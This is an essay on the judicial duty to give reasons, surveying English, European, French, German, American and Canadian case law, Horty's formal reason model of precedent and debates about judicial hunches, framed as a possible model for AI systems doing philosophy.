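# The Duty to Give Reasons: Written Judicial Opinions as a Discipline on Judgment, and as a Model for AI Systems Doing Philosophy

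## What reasons must a court give, and when may it give none?

A judicial opinion, which English lawyers call a judgment, states a court's decision and the reasons for it. It typically sets out the facts and history of the case, the legal question, and the relevant statutes and earlier cases. It then applies the law to the facts, addresses the losing side's main arguments and ends with an order, such as that the defendant must pay, that the conviction stands or that the case goes back for a new trial. When several judges sit together, one usually writes for the majority. A judge who reaches the same result for different reasons may write a concurring opinion, and one who disagrees may write a dissent. In many countries judges have a duty to give reasons, which legally requires them to explain a decision to the people it affects, and an appeal court can set aside a decision that breaches this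 duty. Even so, courts dispose of a great many cases in one line or with no explanation.

The reasons a court must give depend largely on which court it is. A trial court hears the witnesses, settles what happened and applies the law to it. In England and the United States a jury sometimes does part of this work, and juries ordinarily give a verdict without reasons. An appeal court usually hears no witnesses and works from the record of the trial. It checks whether the court below made a mistake that matters, chiefly a mistake of law, and tends to defer on the facts to the judge who saw the witnesses. To review the decision, it needs to know how the trial judge reached the result.

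Courts also use opinions to decide later cases. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must follow, distinguish or overrule, or that it treats as guidance. Only its holding binds later courts, not remarks the judges made in passing. Suppose a court rules that a landlord who knew of a rotten stair must compensate the tenant who fell through it, and adds that a burglar might be treated differently. The ruling about the tenant is the holding, and the comment about the burglar is a remark in passing. If a second tenant falls through a rotten stair that the landlord knew nothing about, the later court may distinguish the first case, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The whole dispute is likely to be about whether the landlord's knowledge matters. Lawyers call a fact that counts in favour of one side a factor, and the best evidence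 of how much it weighed in the first case is that court's published reasoning.

People who want AI systems to do philosophy look to courts because judges decide contested questions without an agreed theory of the right answer. We can test a program by running it and check a proof line by line, but we have no comparable test for whether promises to the dead bind the living. Judges likewise must rule on what is "reasonable" or "cruel", and no later measurement shows who was right. Legal systems instead regulate how judges decide, requiring them to hear both sides, state their grounds in public and reconcile the result with earlier decisions. If those requirements improve judgment, they might also help AI systems do philosophy. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that courts also have power, so their rulings bind the losing party whether or not the opinion convinces anyone.

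### England: from no duty to *Flannery*

English judges have long given reasons for their decisions, but English law has only recently imposed a general duty to do so. A Latin maxim that judges need not explain their decisions dates back to 1661, according to *The judicial duty to give reasons* (2000). One suggestion is that lawyers noticed reasons were never an essential part of a court's official record and wrongly inferred that judges did not need to have any. Even so, English appeal judges mostly gave their reasons aloud, from the bench, when the argument ended, as Ehrenberg describes in *Embracing the Writing-Centered Legal Process*. She writes that the English expected litigants to hold a court to account by watching it decide, while Americans came to expect a full written opinion to read.

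As late as the 1980s, the case law was inconsistent on whether courts had a duty to give reasons. In *Selvanayagam* (1983), the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries, seems to have rejected the duty outright. A year later, in *Lai Wee Lian*, it strongly endorsed the duty, but elsewhere in the same opinion it approved of *Selvanayagam* without suggesting that the two might conflict.

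The Court of Appeal settled the matter in *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, decided in February 1999 but cited by its 2000 law report. O'Hanlon (1999) gives the facts in *Professional judge's duty to give reasons*. The buyers of a flat had a valuer's report that found no undue hazard from ground movement. When they tried to sell, another surveyor from the same firm reported structural movement and their purchaser withdrew, so the buyers sued the firm. At trial each side called an engineer and a valuer as experts. The judge said that he preferred the defendants' experts but did not say why.

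The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial for lack of reasons, although the judge's judgment ran to 29 pages. *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) notes that the parties agreed the evidence allowed his conclusion. A lack of reasons can therefore be a defect whatever the merits of the decision.

Lord Justice Henry gave two grounds for the duty. The first is fairness, especially to the loser, who cannot tell without reasons whether the judge made a mistake that would justify an appeal. The second is that having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes a sound decision more likely, which is a claim about how judges think and needs evidence. He also said that the extent of the duty depends on the dispute. If the only question is which of two witnesses is telling the truth, the judge may have little to say beyond which one they believe. But if the parties have exchanged reasons and analysis,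 the judge must address that reasoning and explain why one side's case is better.

*Flannery* led many losing parties to appeal on the ground that the judge's reasons were inadequate. In 2002 the Court of Appeal used three of these appeals, decided together as *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, to set limits on the duty. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, still treats *English* as the leading authority. Under *English*, a judge need not deal with every argument, and brief reasons are enough if they are clear. Case management decisions often need no reasons, and a costs order needs none if the ground for it is obvious. If a judge's reasons are obscure, the appeal court should check whether the evidence and submissions make them clear. The complaint succeeds only if the losing party, knowing all that material, still cannot understand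 why the judge decided as he did. This is a low standard, because the reasons need only be intelligible to someone who sat through the trial and need not persuade an outsider.

### Europe: one duty, very different texts

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, guarantees a fair and public hearing. Its text does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights reads a duty to give them into it. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), the Court held that courts must give reasons but need not answer every argument in detail, and that the extent of the duty varies with the decision. A state breaches Article 6 if its court leaves it unclear whether the judges considered a point on which the case fundamentally depended. An appeal court may simply adopt the reasons of the court below.

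The judges in *English* read the Strasbourg cases as requiring a court to show that it addressed the essential issues and how it resolved them. They doubted that the cases also require a court to explain why it preferred one piece of evidence to another. On that reading, the trial judge in *Flannery* might have satisfied Article 6. Still, the Convention changed practice in the lowest English courts. Magistrates now give reasons, though Lord Justice Henry had listed them among the exceptions to the duty.

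In France and Germany the duty comes from statute. French judges have had to state reasons since a law of 1790, passed during the Revolution, and the present Code of Civil Procedure makes a judgment without them void. For two centuries the highest French courts gave their reasons briefly, in a single long sentence structured as a syllogism from the code to the result. Their members argued openly about fairness and consequences in internal papers they wrote for one another. According to *Eine andere Geschichte der Begründungspflicht* (Günzl, 2021), German courts began to write and publish reasons only in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and jurists of the time had to work out what this new duty to litigants involved.

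German civil procedure now requires a short summary of the considerations of fact and law on which the decision rests. The court may omit this summary if no appeal is possible and the parties waive it. Germany's Constitutional Court may also refuse to take up a complaint without saying why, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, may reject a hopeless appeal without giving specific reasons.

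How far these traditions differ in practice has mostly been a matter of impression. Spamann, Kunstreich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasons Highest Courts Give*, counted instead. They sampled forty contract opinions from the highest court of each of England, France and Germany, drawn from 1880–89 and from 2007–16, and recorded how each opinion used three kinds of authority: earlier cases, statutes and scholarly literature. (One of the co-authors, Lieberknecht (2026), in *New Empirical Study in Comparative Law*, gives forty per court in each decade. The abstract of an earlier version without France, by Kunstreich, Lieberknecht and Nemeczek (2024), in *The Reasons Highest Courts Give*, gives eighty for two courts over both periods, which fits the smaller figure.)

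Most German opinions already cited precedent in the 1880s, though less often than English ones, and by the 2000s they cited it as often. In both periods, English judges engaged more closely with the cases they cited. Common-law countries, whose law grew largely out of judges' decisions, have a reputation for reasoning from cases, and civil-law countries, with their comprehensive codes, for reasoning from statutes. Germany and France are both civil-law countries, but German opinions did not resemble French ones, and the French court was the exception, if any was. *Case Law in Germany* notes that the legal historian John Dawson wrote in 1968 of a German "case-law revolution" between 1800 and 1945, and the counts are consistent with his account.

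Spamann and colleagues also found that the courts did not converge over the 130 years and came to differ in one new way, as only the modern German court uses academic writing extensively. Forty opinions per court is a small sample, and all of them concern contracts. Citation counts are also a poor measure of how well an opinion answers the parties, and the later sample ends three years before the Cour de cassation gave up its single-sentence style in 2019. Even so, three courts under much the same obligation produced very different texts, so an outsider who knows only that a decision-maker must give reasons can predict little about what those reasons will look like.

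### The United States: reasons at discretion

American judges write the longest opinions but have the weakest general duty to write them. Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury to state findings of fact and conclusions of law, which the judge may do orally. The rule does not cover most rulings on motions. Other duties are scattered; Minnesota, for instance, requires written findings from a judge who departs from the state's sentencing guidelines. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) found that, beyond such exceptions, trial and appeal judges decide for themselves whether a case needs an opinion. The Supreme Court endorsed this for the federal courts of appeals in *Taylor v. McKeithen* (1972), saying that they should have wide latitude over whether and how to write.

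Federal appeal courts shorten or omit their reasons in two main ways. The first is the unpublished opinion, a short text written for the parties that does not bind later courts. Most federal appeal decisions now take this form. The second is the summary affirmance, which is even shorter. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, it can consist of only the word "affirmed" and a reference to the rule. The court may use it when an opinion would have no value as a precedent and a further condition is met, such as that the evidence plainly supports the verdict.

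Both are responses to the volume of appeals. Oldfather reports 3,899 new federal appeals in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003. The Third Circuit disposed of roughly 60% of its cases by summary order between 1989 and 1996, whereas the Eleventh Circuit repealed its rule on affirmance without opinion in 2006 because it hardly used the rule. These courts apply the same federal law, so the difference suggests that local habit has a lot to do with which litigants get reasons.

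The most disputed unexplained rulings are those of the US Supreme Court. Besides the cases it hears in full each year, the Court rules on emergency applications, typically requests to suspend a lower court's order while litigation continues. Critics call this the shadow docket. CBS News explains that the Court decides these applications without the usual full briefing and oral argument.

According to the Brennan Center, the federal government asked the Supreme Court for emergency relief 8 times between January 2001 and January 2017. It asked 41 times in Donald Trump's first presidency, 19 times under Joe Biden, and 33 times in the early part of Trump's second presidency. ProPublica found that emergency cases before the full Court outnumbered cases on its ordinary docket for the first time in the term that ended in the summer of 2025. Common Dreams, citing that analysis, reports 63 emergency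 decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* covers 55 emergency orders between January 2025 and January 2026, 27 of them in cases about the administration.

Stephen Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, tallied the Supreme Court's grants of interim relief to the Trump administration over ten weeks in the early summer of 2025. According to Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why*, seven came with no explanation and about as many came with at least a little. When the majority did write, it wrote briefly. SCOTUSblog's *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (2026) reports that in the 2024–25 term the average majority opinion or order was 732 words, while the average dissent was 2,731, nearly four times as long. SCOTUSblog's introduction to its list for the term that began in October 2025 still describes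 orders that are often unsigned and carry little or no explanation.

When a court gives no reasons, the parties may have to return to learn what its order means. On 23 June 2025, without giving reasons, the Supreme Court lifted an order by a federal judge in Boston that required some due process before the government deported migrants to countries where they had no ties. Eight men were then in transit to South Sudan, and the judge concluded that his separate order protecting them still stood. The government went back to the Supreme Court, which explained on 3 July that the separate order did not stand either. A paragraph of explanation in June would have made the second application unnecessary.

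Later that month, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court added that its interim orders, though not final rulings on the law, should inform how lower courts decide similar cases. Lower judges will find this difficult when an order gives no reasons, because they have to know which factors a decision rested on to follow or distinguish it.

The emergency orders also differ from summary affirmances in the reasons they leave on the record. When an appeals court affirms in one word, the loser usually still has the trial court's explanation of why he lost. When the Supreme Court suspends a reasoned decision without comment, the only reasons on the record are those supporting the decision it suspended.

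### The case for saying nothing

Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any, so the unexplained orders on the emergency docket are an extreme case of a common practice. Cohen's *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons* (2009) ties reasons closely to the rule of law, arguing that a state that must justify its acts is easier to predict and less likely to abuse people. But her *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015) argues that giving reasons can conflict with the guidance, sincerity and efficiency that a court also owes the public.

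Giving reasons can also make a decision a worse guide, though this conflict is the least obvious because reasons are supposed to guide. Later lawyers may apply any sentence in an opinion to a situation the judges never considered, and a plain rule can be easier to follow than the same rule with ten pages of grounds. The reply is that silence guides worse, so if long reasons mislead, the remedy is to give narrower ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that lower-court judges were guessing at the meaning of the Supreme Court's terse orders and looking to the separate explanations that Justice Brett Kavanaugh attached to some of them.

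The duty to give reasons can conflict with candour, in the sense of stating only reasons that the judge believes and relied on. Nine judges may agree on who should win but disagree about why, and if they have to publish one set of reasons, the text will be a compromise that some of them do not believe. A narrow idea of candour forbids only false reasons, so a judge who keeps quiet satisfies it, while a broader one also counts omission as a fault. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) separates such meanings. Concurring opinions can avoid the conflict by letting each judge sign only what he or she thinks, but they are available mainly in common-law courts. French judges deliberate in secret and publish no separate opinions, so they cannot avoid Cohen's conflict this way.

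The Supreme Court lawyer Kannon Shanmugam says in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* that an order without reasoning is sometimes more expedient because it takes time to get the justices to agree on reasoning, though all else being equal he would like more explanation. Omitting reasons saves time for the court that issues the order, but it may make more work for other courts. The judges in *English* pointed out that if a judgment does not show why the judge decided as he did, an appeal court may have to grant a full appeal to find out. English law accepts a few clear sentences as reasons, so a court can usually be brief without omitting them altogether.

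In another study, of a French administrative court, Cohen concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular value, and that how far it empowers the people who receive the reasons depends on how the judges understand the task. That understanding depends in turn, she argues, on the social make-up of their court. A rule that requires judges to give reasons cannot also dictate how they understand the task.

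Some defenders of silence go further and argue that certain decisions are better left unexplained even when judges have ample time to explain them. Their first example is the credibility of witnesses, where putting an impression into words may distort it. English courts partly accept this argument by allowing a judge to say "I believe this one". But a judge who was prejudiced about the witness could say the same words, and a judge who has to mention the contradiction in the evidence or the lapse of memory at least gives the appeal court something to check.

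A court may want to limit its reasons when a hard case would make a bad precedent. In *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the Florida recount in the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court gave reasons but limited them to the circumstances before it. The argument for this is that a court should be free to settle an urgent dispute without making law for every later one. But a reason that applies to one case also applies to others like it, whatever the court intends. If a recount is unfair because counties judge ballots by different standards, then other recounts with different standards are unfair too, or the court must explain what makes this one different.

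The last example is the most attractive. In October 2014 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear appeals from five states after lower courts had struck down their bans on same-sex marriage. Weddings went ahead in those states, the public argument continued, and the Court did not rule on the question until June 2015. Its silence arguably left room for democratic debate that a ruling would have ended. It also left in place the lower courts' fully reasoned opinions, where anyone could read why the bans had fallen.

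## What does it take to answer the parties and to fit earlier cases?

A court's written reasons must be responsive, meaning that they answer the parties' arguments, and must fit earlier decisions, meaning that the court follows the precedents that bind it or explains why they do not apply. A judge can meet one demand and fail the other. For example, she might answer every point in the loser's brief but contradict a ruling from the year before, or follow thirty years of cases but never mention the loser's main argument.

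### Why the parties are owed an answer

The best-known argument for responsiveness starts from what litigants do in court. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, compared ways of settling a question by how the people affected take part. They take part in elections by voting and in contracts by bargaining. In adjudication, where a court or an arbitrator settles a dispute, they do so by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour.

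Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that many impartial officials judge without adjudicating. The judge at a cattle show holds an office and should be fair, but has no duty to let the owner of the losing bull argue his case, or to consider the argument if he does. Fuller was answering the view that the office of judge is what matters in adjudication. On that view, a litigant needs only a judge and a chance to appear, and may then argue, plead for pity or agree to let the judge throw dice.

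If litigants take part in a case by arguing, then anything that prevents their arguments from affecting the decision keeps them from taking part, even if the hearing goes ahead. A judge does this by sleeping through the hearing, or by deciding on a ground that neither side had a chance to address. Having to argue also affects what litigants can ask for. "I want the flat" is not an argument, so a litigant has to base the claim on a principle, and the judge has to decide on principle too.

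Fuller did not think that adjudication strictly requires judges to give reasons, but without them the parties have to trust that the judge understood and used their arguments. On this account, an opinion is chiefly evidence that the parties were actually heard. This is an argument about fairness, and it would hold even if answering the parties never changed a result.

Fuller also thought some disputes are poorly suited to this kind of participation. His example was a collection of paintings to be split equally between two museums. Whether one museum should have the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne. Because every painting's placement depends on the others in this way, the museums cannot argue about one painting at a time.

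### Which arguments need an answer

No court has to answer every argument, and the legal tests differ mainly in what a court may leave out. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) concerned a bar in Madrid that Eusebio Ruiz Torija had leased since 1960. In 1988 his landlord sued to evict him, claiming that keeping someone else's gaming machines on the premises was an unauthorised subletting. Ruiz Torija argued mainly that the machines were lawful. At the end of his legal arguments, he added that the claim was brought after the fifteen-year legal time limit.

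The trial court agreed with him about the machines and did not address the time limit. The appeal court reversed that decision and allowed the eviction, also without addressing the time limit. Spain's Constitutional Court accepted this because it thought the appeal court had implicitly rejected the point by ruling on the rest.

The judges in Strasbourg disagreed, by eight votes to one. Ruiz Torija had made the point clearly, in writing and with evidence, and it would have won him the case if it was right. It also raised a different kind of legal question from the subletting, so a ruling on the subletting did not answer it, and it needed "a specific and express reply". Without one, nobody could tell whether the appeal court had rejected the point or forgotten it.

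The Court left it to the national courts to decide whether the point was sound, and it may well have been weak. The Spanish government argued that it was plainly hopeless, since gaming machines had become legal in Spain only in 1977, eleven years before the lawsuit. Ruiz Torija replied that the authorities had tolerated them earlier and that other people's juke-boxes and billiard tables had stood in the bar before that. The Court refused him compensation for lost money because it could not guess how the appeal would have ended.

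The European Court of Human Rights' *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994), decided on the same day, went further. A Japanese watch company wanted Rita Hiro Balani's trade mark removed from the Spanish register. Spain's Supreme Court dealt with three of her defences but ignored the fourth, that she also owned an older mark, registered in 1934, which took priority over the name the company had registered in Japan in 1951. The government argued that she already knew the answer, because the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument a year earlier in another case between her and the company, but the European Court still found a breach.

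Judge Bernhardt dissented in both cases. In the second he wrote that the Supreme Court hardly had to answer expressly a question it had answered on another occasion. He has a good point if reasons are meant to inform the losing party, because this party already had the court's answer. The majority's position makes more sense if reasons are meant to show that the judges considered the argument in the case before them, which is close to Fuller's view.

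*Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, a summary of *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), sets out what the English Court of Appeal required of judges. A judge should identify the issues that were vital to his conclusion and explain how he resolved them. He need not list every factor that influenced his assessment of the evidence, and sometimes the finding itself makes the reason plain enough.

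Even routine rulings may need some explanation. Gatehouse Chambers' *Always show your working* describes Court of Appeal guidance that judges must record the "critical elements" of their decisions on interim applications and case management.

The English and Strasbourg tests usually require judges to answer the same arguments, because an argument that would defeat the judge's conclusion is vital to it. When a judgment leaves such an argument unanswered, English appeal judges may use the trial record to supply the answer, whereas in the two Spanish cases the Strasbourg judges refused to infer an answer that did not follow from what the national courts had decided.

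The fullest statement of responsiveness is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), which concerns decisions by tribunals and officials rather than by judges. In most cases the reviewing court asks whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct, and it must start from the reasons the official gave instead of working out its own answer first and measuring the official against it. An outcome that someone could have justified is not enough if the official did not justify it.

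Those reasons must address the central issues that the parties raised, and a failure to "meaningfully grapple" with a key argument suggests that the official was not listening. Officials must explain more when the consequences for the person affected are more severe, a principle the Court called responsive justification. But they need not answer every argument or write perfect reasons, and the reviewing court must read their reasons in light of the file. If the law requires no formal reasons, the court looks mainly at the outcome.

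In *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the standard to a tribunal that had given substantial reasons. Earl Mason, a foreign national, had fired a gun during an argument in a bar. The authorities charged him with attempted murder, but a court stayed the charges because of delay. The government then sought to have him declared inadmissible to Canada on "security grounds", under a provision about acts of violence that might endanger people in Canada. Mason argued that this provision covered only threats to national security. The tribunal held that it also covered the safety of individual Canadians, after considering the surrounding sections, a dictionary, an earlier tribunal ruling in Mason's favour and remarks in two court decisions.

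But Mason had made two further arguments from the rest of the statute. First, people found inadmissible on security grounds had fewer ways to seek relief than people found inadmissible for crimes. If a court had convicted Mason, he could have asked for relief on humanitarian grounds, which he could not do without a conviction. Second, when assessing risks before removal, the minister had to consider danger to the public for serious criminals, but danger to the security of Canada in security cases. Both contrasts suggest that "security" meant national security. The tribunal mentioned neither argument. It also did not address his warning that its reading would cover bar fights and schoolyard fights, or consider Canada's treaty duty not to return refugees to persecution.

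The Federal Court of Appeal had overlooked the gaps because the rest of the tribunal's reasoning was good enough to make it confident that the tribunal had considered the two arguments "implicitly". The Supreme Court of Canada drew nearly the opposite inference. The two arguments were central to Mason's case, and when a tribunal answers other points but not the central ones, there is reason to doubt that it noticed them.

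That inference seems right to me as a matter of evidence, though a tribunal may also skip an argument it thinks too weak to mention, and a reader would see the same silence in either case.

The tribunal in Mason's case was also wrong on the law. The Court concluded that Mason's reading of the statute was the only reasonable one, so it did not send the question back. Justice Côté agreed with the result but would have asked directly whether the tribunal's reading was correct. When a reviewer can determine the right answer, her approach is simpler, and the quality of the tribunal's replies matters less.

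### Measuring responsiveness

Lawyers judge responsiveness by reading, which is slow and leaves room for opinion. Oldfather, Bockhorst and Dimmer (2012), in *Triangulating Judicial Responsiveness*, tried to measure it by computer, using briefs and opinions from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. One measure compared the overall language of an opinion with that of the briefs, and the other recorded how far the opinion cited the same cases as the briefs. The researchers applied both measures to 30 cases, analysed the same cases by hand, and found a statistically significant correlation between the computer's results and their own. Marquette University Law School's *Do Briefs Matter?* (2010) describes an earlier version of the work.

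Oldfather and colleagues say that they were mainly testing the method, and 30 cases from one court could not show much about how responsive judges are. The measures also have a weakness, because a judge who copies the winner's brief shares much of its language but may answer nothing the loser said. Mason's tribunal would probably have scored well, since it wrote at length about the same statute and the same word he did. But it did not reply to two particular arguments, and a score for the whole document can easily miss that. A closer test would be to list each side's arguments and look for a reply to each one.

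*The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs*, a later and much larger study, draws on more than 12,000 briefs filed in the US Supreme Court. It separates information found in one brief from information that many briefs repeat, and relates both to the content of the opinions. But the study measures influence, and a court can use a brief's facts without answering its argument.

### Following, distinguishing and overruling

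A court follows a precedent when it applies the holding to a new case, and it overrules the precedent when it declares the earlier decision wrong and no longer good law. A trial judge cannot overrule the appeal court above her, so she can only follow its precedents or distinguish them. Canadian tribunals are not bound by their own past decisions as courts are by precedent, but they must justify any departure from a longstanding practice or a binding court decision.

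The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges should do more than avoid contradicting past decisions. They should look for principles that both fit those decisions and justify them, by showing them in their best moral light. One of his examples was the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A woman was at home when a road accident injured her husband and children. She heard about it some two hours later and went to the hospital, where she saw her family and learned that one daughter had died. She sued for the shock. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident or soon after it, but not people in her position.

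Suppose the judge tries the principle that only physical injury deserves compensation. This doesn't fit the earlier cases, because courts had already awarded compensation for shock. A second principle, that people at the scene deserve compensation but people at the hospital don't, fits every earlier case. It fails as a justification, though, because it is hard to say why anyone's rights should depend on where she was standing. The principle that careless drivers must pay for the shock they could have foreseen does better on both fit and justification.

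Dworkin accepted that several principles might fit past decisions well enough, and that the judge must then choose between them on moral grounds. He also let the judge treat some of those decisions as mistakes. Because fit comes in degrees and Dworkin gave no scale for it, two conscientious judges could disagree about how many precedents a good principle may leave unexplained.

### Horty's reason model

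Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) supports a narrower and more exact idea of fit. Lamond argues that precedents do not create rules in the way that statutes do. If they did, the practice of distinguishing would be hard to explain, because a court that distinguished a precedent would be refusing to apply a rule whose conditions the new case met. On his account, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

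The philosopher John Horty turned this into a formal model, the reason model, in work published from 2011 on. He borrowed its way of describing cases from earlier computer programs that argued about legal disputes. A case in the model consists of a set of factors, an outcome and a reason. Some factors favour the plaintiff (written p1, p2 and so on) and others favour the defendant (d1, d2). The reason is one or more of the factors that favour the winner.

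When a court decides a case, it ranks its reason above all the opposing factors in the case taken together. It follows that any larger set of factors favoring the winner also outranks the opposing factors if it includes that reason, and that the reason outranks any smaller set of the opposing factors. A later court must decide so that no reason ends up ranked both above and below another.

In the case of the rotten stair, the tenant is the plaintiff and the landlord the defendant. Two factors favour the tenant. The landlord knew the stair was rotten (p1), and the stair was the only way into the flat (p2). One factor favours the landlord, which is that the tenant was running in the dark (d1). The first court had all three factors before it and ruled for the tenant because of p1, thereby ranking p1 above d1.

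In a second case, the landlord knew about the stair (p1) and the tenant was running in the dark (d1), but the landlord had roped the stair off (d2). There was another way in, so p2 is missing. The second court has four possible rulings.

| Ruling in the second case | Ranking it adds | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| For the tenant, because of p1 | p1 above d1 and d2 together | Yes |
| For the landlord, because of d1 | d1 above p1 | No, the first court ranked p1 above d1 |
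| For the landlord, because of d2 | d2 above p1 | Yes |
| For the landlord, because of d1 and d2 together | d1 and d2 together above p1 | Yes |

The first case involved no roped-off stair, so the first court ranked nothing against d2, and the second court is free to do so. But the second court may not hold that running in the dark was enough by itself. If it bases its ruling on d2, then d2 ranks above p1 and p1 above d1, which is consistent.

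The missing p2 makes no difference, because the first court did not rely on it. If that court had given p1 and p2 together as its reason for ruling for the tenant, it would have ranked only the pair above d1. The second court could then have ruled for the landlord on d1 alone. The first case would have had the same facts and the same winner, but it would have constrained later courts less.

If the first court had given no reason, later courts would have only its result to work with. The result shows that p1 and p2 together outweigh d1, but not whether p1 alone would have been enough. Such a precedent settles only cases at least as strong for the tenant as the first one, a view legal theorists call the result model. Lower courts are in roughly this position when the US Supreme Court issues an unexplained emergency order. A stated reason applies to more cases than the result it supports, a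 generality that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer stressed.

### Can a court distinguish its way out of any precedent?

For factors of this kind, a precedent forces the result in a new case only if the earlier court's reason is present and the side that lost before has no new factor in its favor. One new factor for that side is therefore enough to free the court from the precedent. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* identifies criteria of this sort, which check for relevant differences between the two cases. A critic can object that no two accidents are quite alike, so a judge who wants to avoid a precedent will always find a new factor.

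A judge who departs from an earlier case needs more than a mere difference between the two. The stair in the second case may have been painted green, but the colour of a stair does not favour either side. The model takes the list of factors as given, however, so nothing in its rankings stops a judge from announcing that the tenant's slippers count for the landlord, even if the slippers are a pretext. Objections have to come from outside the model, from the tenant's lawyer, an appeal court or earlier opinions that treated footwear as irrelevant. Experiments can test how much even a clear precedent influences a judge who dislikes its result.

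A court that avoids following the earlier case by ruling for the landlord because of the slippers also commits itself to ranking slippers above the landlord's knowledge. The next tenant in slippers whose landlord knew about the stair must then lose, even if the judge sympathises with her, unless she has some further factor on her side. Read beside the first case, the published ruling also seems to make slippers more important than running in the dark, which would embarrass the court.

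The commitment that comes with giving reasons will not stop a determined court. With ten factors on each side there are more than a million possible combinations, so a body of precedent of ordinary size leaves most of them open. A court can also avoid the commitment by limiting its reasons to the case at hand, as the Supreme Court did in *Bush v. Gore*. In Horty's terms, it then decides the case without adding a ranking to the record. The model constrains a court only if later courts may hold that court to its reasons.

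Many facts come in degrees, which gives a court more room in dealing with earlier cases. One landlord may have known about the stair for a day and another for a year, but the factor "the landlord knew" applies equally to both. Horty and others have extended the model to cover such scales, called dimensions. Prakken criticises some of these extensions and proposes a less expressive alternative that is arguably easier to apply.

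The most serious objection is that a later court can reinterpret an earlier court's reason, even when the factors are not in dispute. Suppose that in a third case the landlord knew about the stair, the tenant was running in the dark, and no other fact matters. The first precedent forces a ruling for the tenant. But the third court could interpret the first decision as relying both on the landlord's knowledge and on the stair being the only way in. This interpretation still explains why the first tenant won, but it narrows the precedent, as distinguishing does, and lets the third court rule for the landlord. If courts may always reinterpret reasons in this way, the reason model reduces to the result model, and an opinion binds later courts no more than a bare order would.

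One reply is that such a rereading partly overrules the precedent, because it rejects part of what the first court decided, and that only a court with the power to overrule should be allowed to do this. Whether anyone can detect it depends on the wording of the first opinion. If the first court wrote that the landlord's knowledge was enough by itself, the third court has to contradict the text to read it more narrowly. If the first court mentioned both the landlord's knowledge and the fact that there was only one way in, without saying which mattered, the text supports the narrower reading as well as the wider one.

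## How could having to give reasons improve a decision?

In *Flannery*, Lord Justice Henry said that having to give reasons concentrates the judge's mind. That can be true only if the reasons affect what the judge decides. Many lawyers doubt that they do, because they think judges decide first and look for reasons afterwards. The best-known statement of this view comes from a judge describing his own habits.

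In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided cases, drawing on eleven years as a federal trial judge in Texas. He decided easy cases more or less offhand. In a hard case he went through all the material, thought it over and brooded until he had a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that pointed to the answer. He wrote the opinion afterwards and called it the apologia for the decision, in which the judge explains or excuses what he has already decided.

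One of Hutcheson's examples was a patent suit. One side claimed an invention of the highest order, and the other said the device was only a mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would wait for a hunch, got one in favour of the patent, and wrote an opinion to support it. One lawyer believed in hunches and was satisfied. The other had no patience with talk of hunches but accepted the result too because, Hutcheson joked, the legal language had cast a spell on him. On this account, the written reasons persuaded a reader but played no part in the decision.

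A judge's hunch draws on her experience. Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, cites researchers who define intuition as the recognition of a pattern already stored in memory. Such intuition can mislead a judge or show her an angle she would have missed. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats it as a skill. An experienced judge's hunches may well be right most of the time, so a duty to give reasons has to be justified by how it affects the cases where they are wrong.

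### Deciding and justifying

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom answered part of Hutcheson's challenge in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). As Oldfather explains, Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a decision (discovery) from how she shows that the law supports it (justification). If a judge thought of a result while watching the sunset, an opinion about the sunset would show how she reached the result but not whether it was lawful.

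Martin Golding, another legal philosopher, compared this with science. The chemist Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw the flames move like snakes. Chemists judge the structure by testing it, not by how Kekulé thought of it. Golding thought that an opinion tests a proposed decision in a similar way, by showing whether it follows from correct statements of law.

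Wasserstrom and Golding mainly defended judicial opinions against the complaint that these misreport how judges think. But their distinction also gives a reply to Hutcheson, because having to justify a decision can stop a bad one even if the justification played no part in reaching it. For example, a judge may try to justify her hunch, fail, and give it up. Wasserstrom also noticed that, over time, judges may come to favour methods of deciding that lead to more decisions they can justify.

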